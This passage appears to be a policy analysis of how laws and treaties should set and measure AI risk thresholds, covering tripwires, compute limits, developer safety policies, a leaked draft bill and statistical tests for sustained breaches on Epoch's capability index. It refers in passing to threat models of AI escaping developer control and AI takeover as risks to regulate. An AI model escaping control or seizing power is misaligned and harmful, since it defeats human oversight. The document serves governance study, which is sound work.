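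This method also needs risk estimates, but only rough ones. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion. He also asked whether society would adapt before the damage grew that large. AI that helps with fraud might not qualify, for example, because banks would respond to the first incidents by spending more on detection. Cheap safeguards don't need a tripwire, since a developer can adopt them immediately.

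Karnofsky is also concerned about wording. OpenAI's policy at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a weapon, which two testers could interpret very differently. He proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. This is much the same experiment as the one derived above from a tolerable risk. If a model fails an easier test of a skill that the limit eval requires, it probably lacks the capability. If a model passes the limit eval itself, no practical test could then show that it is harmless, and Karnofsky would act as if it might well have the capability.

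Drafters should also say whether safeguards can make a capability acceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while its capability thresholds take safeguards into account. A red line therefore suits a ban, and a capability threshold suits a licence with conditions.

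### Aviation's limit and a 1% monthly risk of takeover

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at that rate would average one such failure every twenty years. Engineers can check the figure against decades of records on engines, hydraulics and crashes, but no such records exist for the worst AI harms.

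The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a far higher limit for each AI company, an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of about 1% a month. This figure is an illustration based on guesses. The project supposes that going from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of takeover. It also supposes that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and that three companies would share the risk. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 0.94% risk in each gives a total risk of about 40%.

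The result depends on the length of the period. The project thinks that domestic rules could add at most about a year. If they extended the period from 18 months to 30, a risk of 1% per company per month would add up to about 60%, so a limit meant to reduce the risk to 40% would have to be stricter.

Measured per hour, a risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times aviation's limit, and the outcome would be far worse. The AI Futures Project calls its figure "enormously high" but expects even 1% to be very difficult to achieve. Its figure is the lowest risk it considers realistic while other countries race ahead, whereas aviation's limit reflects the risk passengers will accept. A constitution would be misleading if it called the lowest realistic risk "tolerable", and a statute should state whether its limit is based on what is realistic or on what people will accept.

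### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked federal AI bill drafted by Anthropic. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

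The numbers match those in California's SB 53, where they have a milder effect. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage risks of that size, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. In Anthropic's draft, the numbers help determine when the government may stop a model.

Fifty casualties is a low figure for a catastrophe, and $1 billion is a tenth of Karnofsky's lower figure. The "imminent" condition is harder to meet. The model in the pathogen example adds a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Those deaths are 200 times the draft's casualty figure, but a judge could well decide that an attack with a 2% annual chance is not imminent. The draft sets no minimum probability, so each judge would have to choose one.

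Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, only the Commerce Department could have a model suspended, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, to do so, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could change the level.

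A court could protect developers from arbitrary decisions. Export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models for more than two weeks in June, and a company in that position has reason to want a clear rule and a neutral judge. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and ways of handling risks from automated AI research. But a court can protect developers without having to find that the danger is imminent, and requiring that finding could delay action until it is too late.

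*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than intended.

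### How developers word their own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds in their safety policies. Early versions of these policies treated autonomy as a danger in itself. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. All three companies have since moved away from autonomy thresholds and towards thresholds for AI research.

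OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it helps as much, relative to 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the upper level, "Critical", is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Few AI thresholds require a change to last for a set period.

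The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost. The 2024 version gave a threefold speed-up as an example, but the 2025 version gives no figure for the first threshold, so "substantially" could mean 20% faster or 200% faster.

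Anthropic has revised its thresholds most often. Its 2024 policy had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds and added another for models that could greatly help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

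Some revisions came just as models approached a threshold. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stricter security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published on 24 February, is organised around risk reports and industry-wide recommendations, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic had published four more versions by 8 July. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

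According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's threshold for AI research now concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the first is about the company's future research and the second is about a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the risk from them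 was low.

A statute with the same wording would have left unclear whether the trigger had been met. A clear statute would need to specify whether the threshold applies to a model or to a developer, whether an expected crossing counts, and what baseline and measure of progress to use. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already accelerated in 2024, before AI did much of the research, so a regulator would have to estimate how much of any later acceleration AI caused, by comparison with how fast researchers would have progressed without it.

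Developers have good reasons to revise vaguely worded thresholds as they learn how to test for them, and a law should allow that too. But it should not let a company that is about to cross a threshold choose the new wording. One safeguard would be to apply a revised threshold only to models whose training starts after the revision, unless the new threshold is stricter.

### Proposed treaty limits

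Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers: those by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter controls above | Computing speed banned above |
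|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, largely because the proposals have different aims. A ban at 10^24 FLOP suits an agreement to stop frontier development altogether. It would halt work that companies have been doing for years, since Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took far more compute than that. A ban at 10^27 FLOP allows models larger than most of today's and relies on licensing to control dangerous models below the threshold. The ban alone would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026.

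The speed limits can be stricter than they look. At 10^20 operations per second, a data centre would reach 10^27 operations in less than four months. At Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19, it would take more than three years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. In practice, their speed limit would stop most such runs well before the ban on total compute applied.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as the main trigger because tests can't find dangers that nobody has thought of, and because a compute limit applies before the model exists. They offer 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling and don't derive it from a particular danger. None of the four numbers has a step-by-step basis like the pathogen example's, and it is hard to see how any of them could, since compute is such a poor indicator of what a model can do.

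A ban with a lower threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could mostly find an unconcealed site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but that detection gets much harder below that size. If each chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a site with 1,000 chips would break a ban set at 10^24 operations in about a month, but would need nearly eighty years to break one set at 10^27. Negotiators who choose the lower threshold must therefore also control who gets chips.

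### Fixed, scheduled and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold keeps the same value until somebody amends it, while a scheduled one changes by a formula. A relative threshold depends on what the leading developers are doing. It might be set, for example, at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

Suppose again that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that better algorithms halve this requirement every nine months. The largest training run also uses 10^26 FLOP today, and its size grows fourfold a year. All three thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the dangerous level.

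| | Today | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the dangerous ability | 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Scheduled threshold, halving every nine months | 10^25 | 2.5×10^24 | 6.3×10^23 |
| Relative threshold, a tenth of the largest run | 10^25 | 8×10^25 | 6.4×10^26 |

The fixed threshold works for about 30 months, but the relative one works for only 12. The relative threshold rises while the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls, so after three years it is a hundred times too high. Relative compute thresholds suit laws that aim to cover the largest developers, but they are a bad way to guard against a fixed level of danger.

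The scheduled threshold does best, but like an entrenched formula, it depends on having the right rate. If the compute needed for the ability actually halves every six months, the tenfold margin disappears after five years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest correcting such errors by lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. If a new model matched last year's best on a broad set of tests with a quarter of the compute, a panel of experts could cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level.

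A threshold can also be relative, based on a model's age. The AI Futures Project proposes that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months ago. If AI progresses at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, those models would be about 10 points behind the newest ones. If progress doubled in speed, they would be 21 points behind, so the rule gets stricter as progress speeds up. A model's age is also easy to check. But the rule only delays the use of a dangerous model for research, since every model eventually becomes nine months old.

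The project's other proposals include limits on how companies divide their compute, such as at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. If a company's total compute tripled every year, that 5% would equal all of its present compute in less than three years.

### Who should choose the number

Schuett and colleagues, from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, surveyed experts in autumn 2024 on how much they agreed with 98 statements about AI thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also widely agreed that training compute should not by itself determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. They disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many tiers there should be.

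Many participants worried about conflicts of interest, since a company that wants to stay below a threshold may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not. The survey is now two years old, and it did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, although some participants doubted that they are. About 70% of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, who may be more favourable to regulation than AI researchers generally.

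A drafter could divide the choice of level among several bodies. The legislature would set the tolerable risk, experts from outside the companies would estimate the attempts and the likely damage, and a regulator would convert the result into a test and publish its reasoning. Developers would comment on each step but have no vote.

### How far below the danger to set the threshold

A threshold should be lower than the level at which a model becomes dangerous, even if every test is accurate, because safeguards take time and models improve in the meantime. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 165, a regulator tests every three months, and a developer needs six months to secure its data centres. At 14 points a year, the leading score can rise by about 10 points over those nine months, so the threshold should be about 154. If scores rose twice as fast, the threshold would have to be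 144.

Compute thresholds also need a margin to allow for improvements after pretraining, which are 5- to 20-fold on the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, and for algorithmic progress between yearly reviews, which is about 2.5-fold. The combined margin is 12- to 50-fold, so if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be dangerous today, the threshold should be between 2×10^24 and 8×10^24 FLOP. The margin should be larger still to allow for measurement errors.

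Large margins catch many harmless models, so if crossing the threshold led to a ban, a margin of 50 would stop much useful work. Two thresholds would help. Above the lower one, a developer would only have to report the model, test it more often and start preparing safeguards. Above the upper one, closer to the dangerous level, the developer would need to have those safeguards working before training continued or anyone used the model.

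## Defining a sustained breach

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a model scores 166 in March, 164 in April and 166 in May. A lawyer could call this one breach, two breaches or none. The sensible answer depends on why the score moved.

### What changes between readings

A finished model is a fixed set of numbers, so its capability hardly changes by itself. If its score falls by two points, the cause is probably the test. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Requiring the score to stay above 165 for ninety days would not help, because the model stays the same throughout. Running the test more times would help, and testers can usually do that within weeks.

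Better tools or further training can raise a model's capability, and a developer can retrain it to remove a skill. Each change calls for a new reading but should not restart the count of high readings. Otherwise, a developer could avoid triggering a rule that requires three high readings by issuing a small update after the second.

Autonomy in use and user numbers go up and down. A manager might approve most of an AI agent's payments in January and hardly any in August, during the holidays. Even an accurate measurement from August would be a poor guide to the rest of the year, so it makes sense to average over several months.

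An average can also hide a dangerous week. Suppose a company's AI agent makes payments, and the share made without approval, by value, is 40%, 45%, 90% and 42% in four successive weeks. The average is 54%, below a limit of 60%, even though the third week was far above it. If one such week could ruin the company, the limit should apply to each week separately.

A market's capability, meaning that of the best model people can use, rises with new releases and can fall when a developer withdraws a model, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June. One way to track it is a running maximum, the best score so far, which Epoch AI uses in some of its trend analyses. Like training compute, a running maximum can't fall, so a waiting period would only cause delay. It suits models that anyone can download, since copies survive a withdrawal. For models that run only on a developer's own servers, a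 law could use the best available model's daily score, averaged over a few months.

### Five tests of persistence

In these formulas, x is a reading, T is the threshold and σ is the standard error, the typical size of the error in one reading.

| Test | The trigger fires when |
|---|---|
| Moving average | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n > T, using the latest n readings |
| k of n | At least k of the latest n readings exceed T |
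| Lower confidence bound | x − 1.645σ > T |
| Cumulative sum | S > h, where each reading changes S to max(0, S + x − T − c) |
| Separate entry and exit levels | x > T₁; the status then lasts until x < T₂, which is lower than T₁ |

A moving average smooths out errors but lags behind anything that is rising. The readings in a twelve-month average are six months old on average, so if the leading ECI score rises by 14 points a year, the moving average stays about 7 points behind it.

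A k-of-n test, such as two readings out of three, is the easiest to explain to a court because each reading is either above or below the threshold, but the test does not account for how far above or below.

The lower confidence bound is the lower end of a 90% interval, so there is about a 5% chance that the true value is below it. Requiring this bound to exceed the threshold protects developers from a score that is too high by chance, but it also means that the trigger fires later when measurements are less precise. Under this test, a law with a time-horizon threshold of 8 hours would not have covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's best estimate for the model was about 12 hours, but the lower bound was 5.3 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so this problem may get worse.

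The British statistician E. S. Page devised the cumulative sum in 1954 for factory inspection. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed the threshold, less a small allowance c each time, and fires when the total passes an alarm level h. With a threshold of 165, an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm level of 2, readings of 165.8, 166.1, 164.9 and 166.4 bring the total to 0.55, 1.40, 1.05 and 2.20, so the trigger fires on the fourth. A rule requiring three high readings in a row would not have fired, because the third reading was just below 165. A single reading of 168 would set off the cumulative sum at once. However, a legislator has to justify two extra numbers, c and h, that mean nothing to the public.

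Separate entry and exit levels produce hysteresis, which makes leaving a status harder than entering it. Suppose a regulator takes a reading every quarter and the true value is exactly at the threshold. With a single level, the status has a 50% chance of changing each quarter, so a company would gain or lose its duties about twice a year. If the entry level is one standard error above the true value and the exit level is one standard error below it, the chance falls to 16%, or about one change every 19 months.

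A quantity that never falls, such as a running maximum, can't drop to an exit level, so the exit has to depend on another condition. In OpenAI's proposal for common limits, as Kaplan describes it, that condition is a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

### How often each test goes wrong

Suppose errors are independent and follow a bell-shaped curve. If the true value is one standard error below the threshold, a single reading exceeds the threshold 16% of the time, giving a false alarm. Requiring three readings in a row above the threshold reduces the chance of a false alarm to 0.4% (0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16). But if the true value is one standard error above the threshold, the same requirement reduces the chance of detecting the breach from 84% to 60%.

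| Test | Fires wrongly (true value one standard error below T) | Fires rightly (true value one standard error above T) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above T | 16% | 84% |
| Two of three readings above T | 7% | 93% |
| Three of three readings above T | 0.4% | 60% |
| Average of three readings above T | 4% | 96% |
| Average of three readings at least half a standard error above T | 0.5% | 81% |
| Lower 90% bound of one reading above T | 0.4% | 26% |

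Requiring the average of three consecutive readings to exceed the threshold by half a standard error makes better use of the readings than requiring each one to exceed it. The average rule catches 81% of the models that are over the threshold, compared with 60% for the other rule, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. It does better because it uses the amount by which each reading exceeds the threshold.

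Using the lower bound of a single reading catches even fewer such models, only about a quarter. But it is faster when a model is far above the threshold, because it doesn't need a second reading.

These rates are for one use of each test, but a regulator will test repeatedly. If the regulator takes an independent reading every month of a model that is one standard error below the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 87%. The chance of three readings in a row above the threshold in that year is about 3%. A law with monthly tests therefore needs a stricter rule than a law with one test before release.

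Developers can also exploit repeated testing. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error above the threshold, and its developer can request retests at will, with only the latest reading counting. The developer then has a 58% chance of getting at least one reading below the threshold within five attempts. The law should therefore count every valid reading.

### Why repeated readings are not independent

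If testers run the same benchmark three times, part of the error is the same each time. The questions may happen to suit the model, or the model may have seen some of the answers in training. Repeating the test reduces only the part of the error that changes between runs.

If the errors in three readings have a correlation of 0.8, a model one standard error below the threshold has a 7% chance of scoring above it three times in a row, about eighteen times the 0.4% in the table. If the errors were identical, the chance would be 16%, and the second and third readings would add no information.

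For most models, Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, sixteen times, which averages out most of the randomness in a model's answers. But the test has only 198 questions. For a model that scores 55%, the choice of questions alone can produce a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, and repeating the test does not reduce it. Epoch's scores have also differed from other testers' for the same model, which Epoch attributes to differences in settings, such as the prompt. If a regulator repeats a test with the same settings, any mistake in those settings will affect every run.

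Readings on different benchmarks share fewer errors than readings on the same one, and for general ability the regulator loses little by using different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation is only slightly higher within a category (0.79) than across categories (0.68). Because these are correlations between models' scores, not between testing errors, they can't go into the calculation above, but they do suggest that two different sets of benchmarks measure much the same general ability. A law could therefore divide the benchmarks into two sets with no questions in common and require readings from both. This works less well for a narrow danger such as building a biological weapon, for which there may be only one good test.

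### How existing rules define persistence

Regulators and economists have dealt with fluctuating measurements for decades.

| Rule | To enter the status | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| US ozone standard (2015) | The year's fourth-highest daily value, averaged over three years, exceeds 70 parts per billion | Average back within the limit, plus an approved plan to keep it there for at least ten years |
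| EU Digital Markets Act | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of three financial years | The European Commission finds that the conditions no longer hold, on request or in a review at least every three years |
| EU Digital Services Act | An average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU over six months | An uninterrupted year below 45 million |
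| Sahm recession rule | Three-month average unemployment is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous twelve months | None |

Ozone forms in hot, still weather, so a city can have a few bad days without having become more polluted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes each day's highest eight-hour average, disregards the three worst days of each year, and averages the fourth-highest values over three years. If those values are 72, 69 and 70 parts per billion, the average is 70.3. The EPA drops the decimal, and 70 meets the standard. States can also ask the EPA to exclude readings affected by exceptional events such as wildfires, much as EU fiscal law excuses a deficit that is "exceptional and temporary".

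The ozone rule also deals with missing readings. To show that it complies, an area needs valid data for an average of 90% of the days in the ozone season over three years, and for at least 75% in each year. But incomplete data can still establish a breach. An AI law should treat missing data the same way, because a developer or operator that controls access to a system can easily cause gaps in the record.

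The standard would suit a limit on autonomy in use, where a few unusual days should not count. It would be very poorly suited to the capability of leading models because a three-year average lags by eighteen months, or about 21 points if capability scores rise 14 points a year.

The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms on which other businesses depend. A gatekeeper must have, among other things, an "entrenched and durable position", and three years of high user numbers are direct evidence of that. A danger from AI may not last that long. Even if the Act covered ChatGPT, the service could not have met the user thresholds for three full years until the end of 2025, because OpenAI launched it in November 2022. Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users but has no three-year test.

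The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission act earlier, by designating a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will soon. The Commission can then apply only some of the duties, which is a useful precedent for imposing lighter duties before a breach is certain.

The Digital Services Act has the clearest hysteresis of the four. A platform can enter on a six-month average of 45 million users, but can leave only after a full year below that number. In 2025 the Commission used this rule to release Stripchat, an adult video site. A drafter can therefore make leaving harder than entering by requiring a longer period, without having to defend two different thresholds.

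The economist Claudia Sahm proposed her rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It is not law, but it shows how a trigger can be designed when delay is harmful. Official committees usually confirm a US recession many months after it starts, and Sahm wanted the payments to begin within a few months. The rule's three-month average removes some of the noise in monthly unemployment figures and delays the signal only slightly.

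In tests on past data, the rule identified US recessions since 1970 early and with very few false alarms. It fired again in July 2024, when the measure reached 0.53, but the economy kept growing. Sahm had warned that immigration might be distorting the rule's signal, since more people looking for work can raise unemployment even while employers are hiring. She had fitted the rule to fewer than ten recessions. An AI trigger fitted to three years of model releases would have an even shorter record, and training methods have changed faster than labour markets.

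### Rival tests on Epoch's index

Epoch AI publishes ECI scores with 90% intervals, which can be used to see how much the choice of test would have mattered. With an illustrative threshold of 142 for the best model on the market, the first model to score above it is OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024. It scores 142.67 in Epoch's table based on data of 1 September 2026.

The lower bound for o1 is 140.92. The first model with a lower bound above 142 is Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.63 with a lower bound of 142.62. Its date in the table is 31 March 2025, 104 days after o1's. At 14 points a year, the leading score rises by about 4 points in that time.

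An older Epoch AI table, covering models up to December 2025, gives slightly different results. The third row below uses a version of the k-of-n test in which the trigger fires once three models score above the threshold.

| Test, with a threshold of 142 | September 2026 table | Older table |
|---|---|---|
| First model with a score above 142 | o1, 17 December 2024 | o1, 17 December 2024 |
| First model with a lower bound above 142 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 |
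| Third model with a score above 142 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 |

The three-model test is the slowest of the three tests in the newer table, at 120 days, but it gives the same date in both tables. It would be a reasonable choice for a law about the general state of AI, such as one requiring a government to publish a national plan, but a poor one for a law about a dangerous model, because the first two models to cross the threshold would not trigger it.

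For a duty on individual models, the two tests differ by more than 104 days. The lower bound for o1 does not exceed 142 in either table, so the lower-bound test would exempt o1 permanently unless further testing narrowed its interval. The interval in the September table implies roughly a three-in-four chance that o1's true score was above 142. By the end of March 2025, the lower-bound test would have covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a test based on the score itself would have covered two models.

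A third option is to use the upper bound, which covers any model that might plausibly be above the threshold. This would have covered four models by the same date, adding o3-mini (141.49) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.80). The threshold would not have been triggered any earlier for the market as a whole, because o1 was about six points ahead of OpenAI's previous reasoning models and no earlier model came close.

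Nobody could have run these tests at the time, because Epoch fixes its scale with two models, one of which, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The dates also assume that a score is available on the day of release, although Epoch needs at least four benchmark results to score a model. The release dates are not settled either, since the older table gives 9 April for the same version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A statute should specify whether a breach begins when a developer releases the model, when testers finish the test or when the regulator publishes the result.

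### Freezing a version of the index

Epoch calculates all ECI scores together, so new results for one model can change another model's score. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch may also revisit the scores of the two models that set the scale.

Such changes can retroactively alter which model crossed a threshold first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower bound was 141.09 in the older table and 142.62 in the newer one. If the law had used the lower bound, Google's model would have been below the threshold when the first table appeared, and Google would have learned months later that it had been the first to breach it. Rankings can also change. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 153.99 to 152.03 in the older table, but GPT-5.2 leads by 153.31 to 153.06 in the newer one. With a threshold of 153, GPT-5.2 would have gone from exempt to covered.

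Recent models' scores have moved further. Lee reported a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, just below the threshold of 165 in this section's opening example. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the same model's score was 166 by 23 October. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 by 11 November.

Epoch also changed its method that month. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* presents the new method, which gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the change moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is small for a chart of progress, but o1 exceeded the illustrative threshold by only 0.67 points in September, so an average-sized change could by itself cancel the first crossing or increase its margin.

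Small technical choices can matter too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) discusses this substitution in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken alone would put a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it only about 22 points above. The effect on the index is much smaller because the estimate also depends on other benchmarks, but a developer's lawyers would still ask why the regulator chose one figure over the other.

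A law can prevent all this by freezing one version of the index. Epoch's code is public and the index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so a schedule to the law could name the code and the benchmarks. That is not quite enough, because running the same method again can give a different answer. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a related model that compares AI with groups of humans. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved some crossing dates by months or years. The schedule should therefore also list the estimated difficulty and slope of every benchmark, so that a new model's score depends only on its own results.

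Frozen versions become less precise as models approach full marks on the listed benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of one very hard mathematics benchmark, in which a score of 50% gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. If those margins are standard errors, a lower-bound test would trigger about 1.2 points late in the first case and 6.6 points late in the second. At 14 points a year, those delays are about one month and nearly six months.

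The regulator should therefore issue a new version perhaps every year, and score the same recent models on both the old and new versions to find the new equivalent of the old threshold. Each version would apply only to models first tested after it takes effect. Findings made under the old version would stand unless someone showed that the testers had made a mistake at the time. Similarly, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes two series for the Sahm rule because the government revises unemployment figures. One uses the latest data, and the other uses the data available in each month.

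A law could also define the threshold by a named model instead of a number. The new method estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. A law could apply to any model with at least a 90% chance of being more capable than the named one. This wording would still work if the scale changed, but not if a recalculation changed the two models' relative positions.

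People who propose ECI thresholds do not always specify a version of the index. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) argues that AI companies should devote a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time a model reaches 205. The record is now 174, and at the recent pace a model would reach 205 in a little over two years. Epoch will probably have recalculated the index many times by then, so a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a model had reached 205.

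### Weighing delay against false alarms

How sure a regulator should be before it acts depends on what each mistake costs. It should act when the probability of a real breach exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed breach)

If a false alarm and a missed breach are equally harmful, the regulator should act once the probability of a breach reaches 50%. If a missed breach is five times as harmful, it should act at 17%, and if it is twenty times as harmful, at 5%. The lower-bound test requires a probability of about 95%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is nineteen times as harmful as a missed breach. That could be true if the consequence is a permanent ban, but it seems unlikely if the consequence is an order to retest a model and guard it more carefully.

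Some harms from AI are irreversible, which makes it worse to miss a breach. A developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) once it has published them or a thief has copied them. A false alarm is usually reversible, but the developer still loses time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, 77 days later, so a thirty-day hold would have used up about 39% of the time that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest numbered model.

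The form of the persistence test determines most of the delay. If the leading score rises 14 points a year, it would gain 42 points during three full years of exceedance, the period used in the Digital Markets Act. A six-month average would lag the current score by about 3.5 points, and the score would rise about 1.6 points while three readings were taken over six weeks. A drafter who wants confirmation should therefore require a set number of readings within a deadline, and keep long periods for quantities that fluctuate.

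Even six weeks can be too long if progress comes in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 beat the previous record by five points, which is more than four months of progress at the average rate. A jump that large can take a model past both a reporting threshold and the danger level above it in a single release.

### Provisional duties on a first reading

A law can impose light, reversible duties after one doubtful reading, without waiting for proof, and reserve heavy duties for a sustained breach. US courts handle emergencies this way. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a longer injunction requires a hearing.

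For AI, provisional duties could begin when a first reading is above the threshold or less than one standard error below it. A reading one standard error below the threshold means there is roughly a 16% chance that the true value is over it, which is a reasonable point to act if a missed breach is about five times as harmful as a false alarm. The developer would have to tell the regulator, secure the weights, keep its test records and allow two more readings within thirty days. It could keep using the model internally under supervision, but it could not publish the weights or give new groups of users access. The breach would count as sustained if the average of all three readings exceeded the threshold.

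If the errors are independent, this rule would apply provisional duties to 98% of models one standard error above the threshold and confirm a breach for at least 93%. It would also apply provisional duties to half the models one standard error below the threshold, but confirm a breach for at most 4%. Correlated errors would make these results worse, so the second and third readings should use different questions from the first.

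The definition could read: "A breach is sustained when the average of three valid readings, taken within thirty days using at least two question sets that do not overlap, exceeds the threshold. The version of the index in force on the day of the first reading applies to all three."

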